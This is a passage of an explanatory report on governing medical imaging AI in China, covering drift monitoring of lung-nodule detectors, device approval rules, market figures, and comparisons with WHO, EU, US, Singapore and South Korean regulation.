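A model that detects nodules can become less accurate without being altered, because the hospital around it changes. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists changes in patients, imaging equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as causes. New patients or equipment change the scans. For example, a new scanner with thinner slices may show tiny spots that were absent from the model's training data. New diagnostic criteria or reporting standards change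 what counts as a correct answer. If radiologists stop reporting nodules under 6 millimetres, a model that still flags them will produce more false alarms.

Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a test of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, in which 91% got worse over time. It warns against treating 91% as the share of pathology tools that will get worse, and the same caution applies to imaging tools.

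Suppose the nodule model reads 1,000 scans a week and has flagged 8% of them over a long period. After a scanner update it flags 11%, or 110 scans instead of about 80. The standard error, which measures how much a week's figure typically varies by chance, is:

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points

The three-point rise is about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, roughly one week in 2,000. The radiology department would know by the end of the week that something had changed, long before biopsies or later scans confirmed any diagnosis.

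This depends on a good baseline. If the 8% came from a single earlier week, it would be uncertain too, and the rise would be only about 2.3 standard errors. Weekly figures also vary more than the formula assumes, for example when winter brings more chest infections.

A hospital should therefore set its limits from its own past data. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes a way to do this called statistical process control, which comes from manufacturing. Staff define a normal range and investigate any result outside it. With limits at three standard errors, the range here would be 5.4% to 10.6%. An unchanged model would set off a false alarm about once every seven years, but a hospital monitoring 17 such models would get one about every five months.

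The alarm could have several causes. The updated scanner may produce sharper images that show real nodules the old images hid, which would make the model more useful. It may also produce more noise that looks like nodules. Or a screening campaign may have started the same week and brought in more people with lung disease. To find the cause, the department could compare updated scanners with the others, then ask radiologists to read a sample of the flagged scans.

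A model can also develop a serious fault without any change in the rate at which it flags scans. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have a nodule. Before the update, the model finds 45 of them and raises 35 false alarms. Afterwards, it finds 35 and raises 45 false alarms. It flags 80 scans in both weeks, but its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70%.

### What hospitals have found

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of monitoring. It describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get automatic alerts every day, check charts every week and review each algorithm every year. They set the limits for run counts using data collected before the current calendar year.

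Many of the problems they found were mundane. The weekly count for one brain-scan tool fell to zero because somebody had renamed a type of scan and the system stopped sending those scans to the tool. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on images from a new kind of CT scanner because the images were too large and the slices too thin. Specialists then had to draw the outlines themselves, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Each failure looked like a separate problem when staff reported it, and the pattern became clear only at the annual review.

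In most of these cases the software stopped working, which is easier to notice than a decline in performance while it keeps running. Cook and colleagues don't report a measured fall in diagnostic accuracy for any of the 17.

Even extensive testing on past scans may not be enough. In the British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough that the team had to reset the model's cut-off score. With the old cut-off, the system would have recalled the wrong number of women.

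The clearest evidence on software updates comes from an ultrasound study, *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that judge whether a breast lump is cancerous, partly from its stiffness. A doctor measured 385 patients with both the old and the new version of the ultrasound software, so differences between patients could not explain the results. The average first stiffness reading rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second with the new version. One model's AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and another's from 0.872 to 0.934, while a third's fell from 0.894 to 0.847. The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the two rises. Still, a hospital could not have predicted from the update alone whether its model would improve or get worse.

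Some models show no clear drift. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) followed a lung-nodule system at one hospital for three years, using about 1,600 cases from each year. The share of modified nodule diagnoses was 7.2% in the first year, 8.4% in the second and 6.1% in the third, with no significant trend.

An alarm can also signal a real change that does no harm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that the Israeli health provider Clalit used to predict which patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test. The researchers reran the model with and without a correction and concluded that a shift in a more important input could have affected the scores. Clalit's model did not use images, but a change of scanner could likewise alter a detail that a nodule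 detector hardly uses.

Measuring accuracy directly is slow when the disease is rare. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) evaluated a commercial tool for detecting unexpected blood clots in the lungs. Among the 4,344 scans the tool analysed, only 32 showed a clot, and the tool found 21 of them, a sensitivity of 66% (95% confidence interval about 48% to 80%). A hospital with these figures could not tell whether a modest drop in sensitivity was real or due to chance.

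The tool also never analysed 1,179 other scans, or 21% of the total, because the hospital had not set up its system to send those types of scan to the tool. Three of these scans showed a clot. A committee that asked only how accurate the tool was on the scans it analysed would have missed this.

### Who watches the model after the study ends?

Under Article 25 of the 2023 Measures, the committee bases its follow-up review on the researchers' reports, which normally end with a final report. If the hospital then buys the finished nodule detector as an ordinary product, there may be no study, no lead researcher and no application for the committee to review. Under Clause 5.3, the committee should still watch for drift after the model goes live. The manufacturer has its own duties under the device rules, but the guidelines don't require it to share its findings with the committee.

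Even during a study, a yearly review is too slow to protect patients. In the example where sensitivity fell to 70%, the model missed ten more nodules a week, which could add up to 520 by the next annual review. Radiologists would catch some of them, though probably not all. The 2026 measures help because they require the head of a project to promptly report any change in ethical risk, and they allow the committee to suspend the work. They also require the committee to check in advance that the team has a plan for continuous monitoring.

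It makes sense for the radiology department to monitor the model every week, and for the committee to approve the monitoring plan and hear about any breach of the limits. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) reports, however, that many institutions use AI without a lasting system for monitoring it, and recommends a named owner and clear rules for when to stop using the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) adds that monitoring often relies on manual checks and informal complaints from users.

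*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a better tool, a hospital system that first runs a new model in "silent mode", without showing doctors its results. The system then logs the input, output, time and model version for every scan, along with the doctor's response. This log would satisfy much of clause 5.3 on traceability. It would also let staff detect a change in the scans before they know whether accuracy has changed.

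A committee cannot use logs alone to find nodules that both the model and the radiologist missed. The paper on autonomous X-ray reporting suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the images that the AI called normal. This works, but it takes months. In the example, the model clears 920 scans a week, and the number with a missed nodule rises from five to 15. If radiologists reread 50 cleared scans a week for ten weeks and caught every missed nodule, they could expect to find about eight instead of three.

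Under Clause 5.3, the committee should also look for new problems each time the developer releases a new version of the model. During a study, a changed plan goes back to the committee under Article 23 of the 2023 Measures, although two members can approve a small change. The rules don't specify whether retraining the same model on 5,000 more scans counts as small. Since a new version can make different mistakes, the committee would do better to require that each one be tested on the same set of scans.

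### Do committees have the expertise and the time?

There is little direct evidence on whether ethics committees in China have AI experts, and no published count seems to exist. *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析*, a 2025 paper on reviewing medical AI research, recommends bringing in specialists in software engineering and computer science. This suggests that many committees lack them, but it doesn't show how many. The industry ministry's explanation also mentions a lack of technical tools and incomplete standards, but it describes companies, not hospitals.

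The workload seems to be growing. *研究者发起的临床研究科学性与伦理审查共性问题及解决方案研究* (Xing Lihan, Guo Shuilong and colleagues, 2025), a paper about Beijing Friendship Hospital, reports a rapid rise in studies that doctors start themselves. Many nodule studies would be started this way. The quality of doctor-initiated studies is uneven, and some are poorly designed. Weak applications take longer to review, but the 30-day limit stays the same.

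On 9 May 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a pilot programme for AI ethics review. It would start in regions that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that the pilot was to run from 1 June to 30 November. Provinces would nominate one or two cities each, and the cities would set up review centres for organisations without a committee. The plan also called for at least three expert checks of high-risk projects, more than five new standards and a database of cases. The lessons would inform the high-risk list.

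The pilot ended only days ago, and the ministry does not seem to have published any results. When it does, they will need careful reading, because three expert checks are very few and none has to involve medicine. Cities that perform well can also receive funding and other benefits, which gives them a reason to report success.

The review centres could be the most useful part for small hospitals, which may never have enough AI projects to justify hiring a specialist. Under the 2026 measures, a centre may review a project or carry out the later expert check, but not both for the same project. The 2023 Measures also let a hospital delegate a review to a regional committee or to a hospital of the same grade or higher. Either arrangement gives the nodule team a better-informed review, but an outside committee knows less about the hospital's scanners and daily routine.

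Hospitals can also avoid repeating each other's ethics reviews. In December 2025 the China Anti-Cancer Association issued a standard, *肿瘤临床研究伦理审查互认技术规范*, on how hospitals can recognise each other's reviews of cancer studies. If the nodule team tested its model at five hospitals, one committee could do the full review and the other four could confirm it. Shared review saves the most time on questions that are the same at every hospital, such as the study's purpose and the developer's conflicts of interest. It is a poor substitute for checking how the model performs on each hospital's scanners, and the 2023 Measures still require every participating committee to follow up its own hospital's part of the study.

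## What do the guidelines add to the approval of medical AI products in China?

The guidelines add few technical tests for a company that wants to sell an imaging model, because the device regulator already asks for more detail on data, accuracy and updates than the guidelines do. They add more on patients' choices, researchers' financial interests and proof of health benefit. They also cover research that never leads to a product.

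### When does a model become a medical device?

A model is a medical device if it analyses data from another medical device, such as a CT scanner, for a medical purpose. Beijing's draft inspection guide for makers of AI devices applies this definition to both separate programs and AI built into a machine. Under national classification principles from 2021, a program that works only from the conclusions of written reports normally isn't a medical device. A nodule detector therefore needs approval, while a tool that rearranges finished radiology reports probably doesn't.

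China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. Provincial authorities approve Chinese-made class II devices, and the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approves imported class II devices and all class III devices. The latest revision of the device regulations took effect on 20 January 2025, according to a 2026 Hong Kong listing document.

An AI product's class depends on what it does and how well established its algorithm is. Chambers reports that software with a low-maturity algorithm is class III if it helps a doctor decide and class II if it doesn't. For mature algorithms, the national device catalogue sets the class. Under the 2019 review points for deep-learning software, noise reduction, outlining and measurement do not count as decision support.

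A nodule detector is class III under the review guide for such products, *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则* (2024). If the team sold only a tool for measuring nodules that a radiologist had already marked, it could reasonably argue for class II and then probably avoid a clinical trial. Zhang and Yan (2026) counted 31 class II products in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, and only two had a clinical trial. Makers therefore have a reason to describe their products modestly, even if doctors will use the measurements to decide on surgery.

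### What the regulator asks for

The maker of a class III device submits evidence of safety, effectiveness and quality, and the NMPA's Center for Medical Device Evaluation carries out the technical review under the 2021 registration measures. The nodule guide describes the evidence expected. Like the ethics guidelines, the guide is not compulsory, and a maker may use other methods if it supports them with detailed data. But the maker can't sell the product without registration, so a reviewer who finds the evidence weak can block its sale.

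**The data** should come from all parts of China, and the maker may not hand-pick scans to improve the results. It should report how many scans it discarded and why. It should also list the labellers' hospitals, job titles, experience, training and workload, and explain how other staff review the labels and settle disagreements. The Beijing draft would stop anyone from doing more than one of these jobs. The maker must prove that no scan appears in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Public collections may not serve as the evaluation database, probably because a model may already have learned from them. *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分》* explains a 2022 industry standard that adds requirements for documenting datasets and a method for assessing their quality.

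The maker also has to show that it used enough training data. It trains the model on increasing numbers of scans, tests each version and plots accuracy against the number of scans. Accuracy should rise and then level off. If it is still rising with the largest number of scans, more would probably improve the model.

**For accuracy**, the nodule guide sets no minimum sensitivity. The maker chooses and justifies its own thresholds and gives a confidence interval for every figure. It reports results separately by nodule size (for example, 4 to 5 millimetres and 5 to 8 millimetres), density, age, sex, scanner manufacturer and radiation dose. If the model does worse in one group, the maker has to explain why and state a restriction in the instructions. An ethics committee could use this approach when applying the "appropriate standard" in clause 5.2.

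Clinical trials are the usual evidence for high-risk products. Of the 123 class III products that Zhang and Yan counted, 116 had one.

**Updates** need approval if they could affect safety or change what the product is for. According to Chambers, a model that can learn from new patients must have that function switched off or used only for research until the NMPA approves the result. The nodule guide requires version numbers that distinguish a new algorithm from new training data, and major updates from minor ones.

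In Announcement 63 of June 2025, the NMPA said it would simplify the procedure for updates that improve a model's performance without changing its core algorithm. Hospitals would get useful improvements sooner. But a version that is better on average can be worse for one group of patients, so a lighter NMPA check would make the ethics committee's review of new versions under clause 5.3 more important.

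After a product goes on sale, its maker must monitor harmful events, re-evaluate the product and recall it if necessary. These duties work better for a crash or a mislabelled image than for a slow loss of accuracy, because a missed nodule may not be discovered for a year. The NMPA plans to define types of harmful event specific to AI. Zhang and Yan found no safety recalls among the approved products, but they suggest the market's short history and limited public data may explain this. The lack of recalls is therefore weak evidence that the products are safe.

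### The market

Zhang and Yan counted 154 approvals from 2020, when China approved its first AI device, to 30 June 2025. The annual number rose from 9 in 2020 to 45 in 2024, and another 20 came in the first half of 2025.

| | Approvals | Share of 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Class III | 123 | 79.9% |
| Radiology | 106 | 68.8% |
| Products that use CT | 96 | 62.3% |
| Four largest makers | 59 | 38.3% |
| Makers based in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen or Hangzhou | 120 | 77.9% |

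The count includes separate approvals for major changes, so the number of different products may be lower. The researchers searched product descriptions for terms such as "deep learning", so they may have missed products whose descriptions did not mention AI.

Yukun and United Imaging had 17 approvals each, Infervision 14 and Deepwise 11. Lung-nodule detectors were the most common type, with 14. Only three products used ultrasound and four were for paediatrics. Device approval can't do much for the vulnerable groups in clause 3.2, because the regulator judges only the products that makers choose to submit.

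Newer figures for AI alone are scarce. The NMPA approved 76 innovative devices of all kinds in 2025, up 17%, according to 环球网's *国家药监局:2025年获批上市创新医疗器械76个 同比增长17%*. It also gave priority approval to 25 devices, up from eight. In December it published a list of high-end devices that can apply for priority review. In Zhang and Yan's count, only 23 AI products had used any of the special routes, and 19 of those had used the route for innovative devices.

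### The guidelines and the device rules compared

The middle column below describes the nodule guide and the general device rules. Other kinds of imaging software may face slightly different demands.

| Guidelines | Device rules | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor makes the final decision (3.3) | The doctor must confirm the software's results, and the software cannot replace the doctor | Little |
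| Patient may know about AI and refuse it (3.3) | No matching demand in the nodule guide | A new expectation for hospitals |
| Consent and irreversible masking (4.2, 5.1) | Scans must be lawful and masked | More detail, mostly from privacy and research law |
| Conflicts of interest (4.4) | No matching demand in the nodule guide | Disclosure and a plan to manage conflicts |
| Common labelling standards (5.1) | Written rules, staff records, review and arbitration | Nothing; the device rules are stricter |
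| Synthetic data (5.1) | Explain the generator and compare the enlarged dataset with the real one | Labelling, and a ban on using synthetic data to avoid ethics review |
| "Appropriate" accuracy (5.2) | Justified thresholds with confidence intervals | Nothing |
| Tests across scanners, hospitals and populations (5.2) | Results by scanner, patient group and scan settings | Little |
| Bias indicators (5.2) | Results by group before approval, with restrictions if needed | Continued monitoring, and protection from discrimination |
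| Explanation of black boxes (5.2) | Warnings and limits on use; the regulator often encourages heat maps | An explanation that doctors and regulators can understand |
| Measurable health benefit (5.2) | Clinical evaluation of safety and effectiveness | A higher goal than accuracy |
| Drift and new versions (5.3) | Reports of harm, recalls and approval of changes | A role for the ethics committee |

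The device rules left AI ethics to other documents. The 2019 review points expressly exclude it, along with data ownership, though they tell makers to consider the relevant rules.

The goal of health benefit is probably the most valuable addition. A nodule detector can gain approval by helping radiologists find more nodules, even if nobody has checked whether patients live longer or only have more follow-up scans. Clause 5.2 calls for that evidence. But a maker that already has its certificate has little commercial reason to collect it, and the NMPA only "supports" studies after sale. Hospitals could demand the evidence when they buy.

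Hospitals must act to uphold the patient's right to refuse, since a manufacturer can't offer patients a choice through its instructions alone. However, a company that followed only the ethics guidelines would be badly prepared for device review on accuracy and labelling.

### Work the regulator never sees

If the nodule team publishes a paper but doesn't seek approval for a product, an ethics committee will look at its consent forms, labels and claims, but no device reviewer will. The guidelines give the committee a checklist written for imaging. In Announcement 63, the NMPA also promised to give advice earlier, during product development, but that helps only projects intended for the market.

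A hospital that builds a nodule detector for its own patients can study the model with ethics approval, but using it routinely risks penalties, because those for unregistered class II and III software cover use as well as sale. Chambers reports that authorities can confiscate the software, impose fines or suspend business, and that they have already penalised the use of unregistered AI software.

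A Chinese pilot covering 30 medical institutions in seven provinces lets hospitals make their own reagents for laboratory tests, and 17 had been through the filing process by early 2026. There seems to be no equivalent legal route for imaging software. The guidelines can shape how a hospital develops and tests its own model, but they can't authorise its use in ordinary care.

That leaves the hospital with three realistic choices: keep the model in a study, run it without showing doctors the results, or find a company to register it. The study could turn into routine use if the hospital renewed it every year and ran every chest CT through the model. Patients would then be getting an unapproved product, even if they had signed consent forms. The ethics committee could prevent this by asking at the start for an end date and a plan for registration.

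The boundary between software that counts as a medical device and software that doesn't may move as hospitals build more language models. A model that summarises written reports may not be a device, but one that reads the scan and drafts the report almost certainly is. In Announcement 63, the NMPA said it would study how to classify medical large models and workflow software. It also said it would develop review guidance for large models and for products that detect several diseases.

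### The drive to spread AI

The NMPA controls which products reach the market, but other parts of the government want hospitals to use more of them. In November 2025 the National Health Commission and four other departments issued a plan for AI in healthcare. Its goals for 2027 are high-quality health datasets, specialised medical models and wide use of AI assistance in clinics and hospitals. Its goals for 2030 are AI assistance in nearly all primary care and general use of imaging AI in hospitals of the second grade and above, which include most county hospitals.

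These targets measure availability, so a county hospital could meet them by installing a nodule detector that its radiologists ignore or that works poorly on its older scanner. The guidelines' tests across hospitals and their goal of improving health would be useful additions.

The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs the public health insurance system, is also connecting hospitals' scans through a national imaging cloud. The cloud is mainly meant to let doctors open scans taken at other hospitals, which should reduce repeat examinations. It could also make external validation much easier, because a team could test its model on scans from many hospitals without collecting each set separately. But patients had those scans taken for treatment, so using them to train a model would raise the consent problems of clause 4.2. A store of that size would also need the high-grade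 protection in clause 3.4.

### The 2026 imaging contest

The insurer and the Guangxi regional government ran a contest for imaging AI this year. The official notice listed eight tracks, including lung cancer on CT, breast cancer on mammograms and thyroid cancer on ultrasound. The guidelines came out in the middle of the preliminary rounds, which ran online from 1 August to 30 September. The final was due in Nanning in mid-October.

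Before looking for disease, each model had to pass two basic checks: telling scans of real people from scans of dummies or objects, and spotting duplicated or spliced images. Both skills would help an insurer catch false claims. They are not closely related to the guidelines' concerns, although a hospital would also want to know if a patient's scan was a copy of someone else's.

The contest followed some of the guidelines' advice. The organisers supplied separate training and test sets, with labels checked by medical experts. They masked the data so that nobody could trace it back to a patient, and teams could use it only in a closed system, without taking screenshots. In the final, the judges were to consider robustness, clinical value and explainability as well as performance.

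The preliminary scoring was narrower. It relied mainly on automated measures of performance and speed, and the experts reviewed only the models' output. The notice's criteria do not include results by age or sex, so a model that missed more cancers in older women could still have won.

The prizes for strong winners include priority for new or revised entries in Guangxi's price list for medical services, priority when the region promotes products to its top-grade hospitals, and some money for development. The notice does not mention NMPA registration, which a winner would still need before hospitals could rely on its model for diagnosis. A region eager to show results might be tempted to promote a model before the device review is finished.

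### Who pays for AI-assisted reading?

Patients generally don't pay extra when AI helps read a scan. The insurer's November 2024 price guide for radiology added an entry for AI-assisted diagnosis at the same price as the ordinary examination. A hospital can use AI or rely on its staff, but it can't charge for both. The stated aim was to let mature AI into clinics without raising patients' bills.

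This protects patients from paying for software that may not help them, but it means the hospital has to recover the cost through faster reading or fewer staff. Suppose a hospital reads 60,000 chest CTs a year at eight minutes each. United Imaging claims that its nodule software improves reading efficiency by about 26%. If that means 26% more scans an hour, the time per scan falls to about 6.3 minutes and the hospital saves about 1,650 hours a year, roughly the working time of one radiologist.

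The saving depends on radiologists spending less time on each scan. If they first read every scan without the AI, to avoid following its mistakes, most of the saving disappears. The price rule therefore unintentionally discourages careful use of clause 3.3. Guangxi's promise to give winning products priority on its price list could change this incentive if it led to a separate charge. But a payment for each AI reading would encourage hospitals to run the software on patients who don't need it. A payment tied to evidence of benefit, or to regular checks of the model's accuracy, would fit the guidelines better.

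### How much do hospitals use it?

The best available figure for the spread of imaging AI comes from a seller, United Imaging, which says that more than 2,000 hospitals have its nodule software, according to Zhang and Yan. That is about 5% of China's more than 38,000 hospitals. The total for all makers must be higher, because there are other approved nodule detectors. United Imaging also claims that its software raises the detection of nodules by about 32%, but that figure doesn't measure how many more cancers are caught in time.

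An installation figure doesn't measure how many scans the software reads or how often doctors look at the result. The named examples are also mostly leading city hospitals. Chambers lists Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and the China-Japan Friendship Hospital in Beijing among the hospitals working with large technology firms on imaging and other uses.

There seems to be no reliable national count of county hospitals that regularly use imaging AI, which is a serious gap given the 2030 goal. County hospitals may have the most to gain from the technology, because many have few experienced radiologists. A detector that finds an early cancer there could spare a patient a long journey or a late diagnosis, which would serve the fairness principle.

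County hospitals may also be where errors do the most damage, since inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A county radiologist working alone may have nobody to ask when the software's result doesn't seem to match the scan. It would be sensible for a county hospital to test a nodule detector on a few hundred of its own scans before using it, with a larger hospital checking the results. The imaging cloud could make this fairly cheap, but neither the guidelines nor the device rules require hospitals to test an approved product they buy.

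## How do the guidelines compare with rules in other countries?

The guidelines share most of their values with guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO). They differ more from American, European and South Korean laws. They are stricter than most of these laws on old scans and the doctor's role, but much weaker on enforcement.

Only two of the 18 items in the guidelines' reference list are foreign: the WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health and a 2024 guide to synthetic data from Singapore. The guidelines don't show which clauses draw on which source, so readers can only infer borrowing from similar wording.

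### What came from the WHO

WHO (2021) announced its guidance on 28 June 2021 as the first global report on AI in health. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, later republished it as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). China had some part in writing it, since the expert group included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The WHO guidance and China's guidelines each have six principles, but they don't match one to one.

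| WHO principle | Where the idea appears in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Clause 3.3; privacy, which the WHO treats as part of autonomy, has its own principle in 3.4 |
| Well-being, safety and the public interest | Clauses 3.1 and 3.5 |
| Transparency and explainability | Clause 3.6 |
| Responsibility and accountability | Not a principle; moved to clause 4.3 |
| Inclusiveness and equity | Clause 3.2 |
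| Responsive and sustainable AI | Not a principle; drift monitoring in 5.3 and a phrase on sustainable development in 3.1 |

The guidelines leave out much of what the WHO covers outside the principles, including AI's effects on health workers' jobs and the climate, and the power of large technology companies. Some of this has little to do with medical imaging. The more serious omission is liability, to which the WHO gives a chapter. One option it discusses is a fund that compensates injured patients without proof of fault. This could help the woman with the missed nodule if neither the radiologist nor the model's maker was to blame.

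The WHO's guidance also has an annex with separate advice for developers, health ministries and care providers. The first question listed for hospitals is whether the AI is necessary and appropriate. China's guidelines have no such list, so a Chinese hospital could use the WHO's when it buys a nodule detector.

The reference list omits at least two later WHO documents. The October 2023 document covers the regulation of health AI, including documentation, data quality and validation. The January 2024 document has more than 40 recommendations on large models that handle text, images and other data. It would have been a useful source because the guidelines' definition of hallucination includes errors by these models. It calls for independent audits of widely used models after release, with published results broken down by groups such as age and disability. Clause 5.3 of the guidelines leaves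 monitoring to the hospital's own ethics committee and does not mention publication.

### What came from Singapore

The definition of synthetic data in the Chinese guidelines may come from the *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) by Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission. Both texts describe synthetic data as the output of a mathematical model, an algorithm or AI, and both mention using it to enlarge training sets.

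The two texts address different risks. PDPC is mainly concerned that someone could identify a real person from synthetic data. It recommends five steps: understand the source data, prepare them, generate the synthetic data, measure the risk of re-identification, and manage the remaining risk. Clause 5.1's paragraph on synthetic data covers misleading patterns, bias and honest labelling, but not re-identification. A hospital could therefore follow that paragraph and still release a synthetic scan that closely copies a patient's real one.

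PDPC's steps are written for tables of data, so they would need changes before a hospital could use them for scans. For more complex data, such as images, PDPC advises hiring experts. It also suggests removing outliers from the source data before sharing, since unusual people are easier to identify. In a hospital archive, the outliers include patients with rare diseases, whom clause 3.2 is supposed to protect. But PDPC lets an organisation keep outliers it needs, with extra safeguards.

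Singapore revised PDPC's *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) on 20 July 2026 and dropped "proposed" from the title. The Chinese guidelines came out five weeks later and still cite the old version. This makes little practical difference, because the revised steps, like the old ones, deal with tables.

### Five points of comparison

South Korea is the Asian example here because its general AI law has been in force since 22 January 2026 and names medical devices.

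| | Legal force | Consent for old scans | Evidence | Doctor's role | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's guidelines | Voluntary | Waiver needs an earlier signed form and anonymised scans | Tests up to multicentre studies; no pass mark | Makes the final decision | Ethics committee watches for drift |
| WHO guidance | Voluntary | Discusses broad consent | Safety, accuracy and efficacy for a defined use | Humans control medical decisions | Continuous assessment |
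| Singapore's guide | Voluntary | Not covered | Checks on usefulness and privacy risk | Not covered | Controls on remaining privacy risk |
| European Union | Binding; AI Act duties for devices start in 2028 | Varies by country | Clinical evaluation, plus AI Act tests | A trained person must be able to oversee and override | Maker and hospital both monitor |
| United States | Binding | Often not needed if identifiers are removed | Usually a comparison with an existing device | Depends on the authorised use | Reports of harm; some updates approved in advance |
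| South Korea | Binding | Often not needed for coded research data | Device approval, plus a risk plan | Human oversight | Risk management and records |

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will put far more pressure on companies than the guidelines do, but its main duties for medical devices don't apply yet. According to the International Bar Association, software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it. This would normally include software that detects nodules. Its maker will have to manage risks, use representative data, keep logs, test accuracy and design the product for human oversight. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

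The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to allow time for technical standards and other support. Members of the Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

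Besides a delay, the device makers' trade body, MedTech Europe, wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complained that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not. But Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify devices, argues that moving medical devices to the other list in the Act would not have changed what developers must do, because the same requirements would have moved into device law.

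A shortage of certifiers could be a bigger problem. The 2026 regulation lets existing device certifiers assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. Certifiers that have not received a new designation by then could delay products that are otherwise ready.

The EU rules may change again before 2028. A proposal to simplify EU device law, intended to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025), would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Parliament's health committee has adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación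 de los reglamentos*, 2026). EU governments must also agree.

The AI Act is hard to compare directly with the guidelines because its **research exemption** covers the stage on which the guidelines are most detailed. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI built only for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A university team could therefore train its nodule model and test it on old scans without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, though privacy law and ethics review would still apply.

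*Ethical and Regulatory Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Research*, a review by European researchers, describes the lack of clear rules for early research as a problem. Study plans often don't describe the model or the data used to train and test it, and ethics committees judge the plans by different criteria. The review proposes dividing AI studies into training, real-world testing and monitoring after sale, with requirements that increase at each stage. The Chinese guidelines already give committees a common list for early work, which is probably the best reason for a European committee to read them.

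**South Korea's law** has milder penalties than the EU's. Suppliers of "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices, must manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, provide for human oversight and keep records. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. For a large company, losing device approval would be a much greater threat than a fine.

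### Old scans in different countries

In the earlier example, a hospital has chest CTs from 10,000 patients who came for treatment and signed nothing about research. In China, clause 4.2 probably doesn't let the committee waive consent.

In the United States, the hospital could probably go ahead. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, covers information only if researchers can readily identify the person. Under federal health privacy rules, the hospital can share the scans, even with a company, once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and full-face images. If the researchers need identifiable scans, an ethics committee can still waive consent when the risk is minimal, the study wouldn't be practical without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm patients' rights or welfare.

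South Korean privacy law lets researchers use coded data for scientific research without consent, even if the research is privately funded. The hospital could therefore keep the list linking codes to patients and later tell the team which nodules became cancer. A separate bioethics law lets an ethics committee waive written consent if obtaining it is impractical, the risk is very low and there is no reason to think patients would refuse.

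EU privacy law allows research without consent where EU or national law provides a basis and safeguards, so the rules vary by country. In Germany, a 2024 law lets hospitals use their own treatment data for research but generally doesn't let them pass the data to others. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space is due to let researchers and companies across the EU apply to use most kinds of health data in a secure system, including to train AI. Patients will be able to opt out.

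This is probably the difference that research teams would notice most. An American company could train on archived scans that its Chinese competitor could not. The Chinese rule gives patients more say, at least formally, since an American patient may never learn that a company used their scan. But it also excludes patients whom the hospital can't trace to ask permission. South Korea's approach, in which the hospital keeps the codes, seems the best compromise for a nodule study.

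### Evidence and planned updates

China's guidelines set no minimum accuracy, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU generally don't set one for imaging software either. Most AI devices reach the American market after the maker shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. For programs that mark nodules on chest X-rays, the federal regulation also requires tests showing that they improve readers' performance. Clause 5.2 of the Chinese guidelines sets a higher goal, a measurable health benefit, but Chinese teams don't have to meet it.

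Companies would see a clearer difference when they update a model. In the United States, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

For the nodule detector, a plan might allow retraining on scans from two new types of scanner. The maker would test each new version on the same 2,000 scans, never used for training, and could release it only if sensitivity stayed above 90% and false alarms did not rise. A new function, such as estimating the chance of cancer, would fall outside the plan and need a new application. In China, an update that could affect safety needs approval before release.

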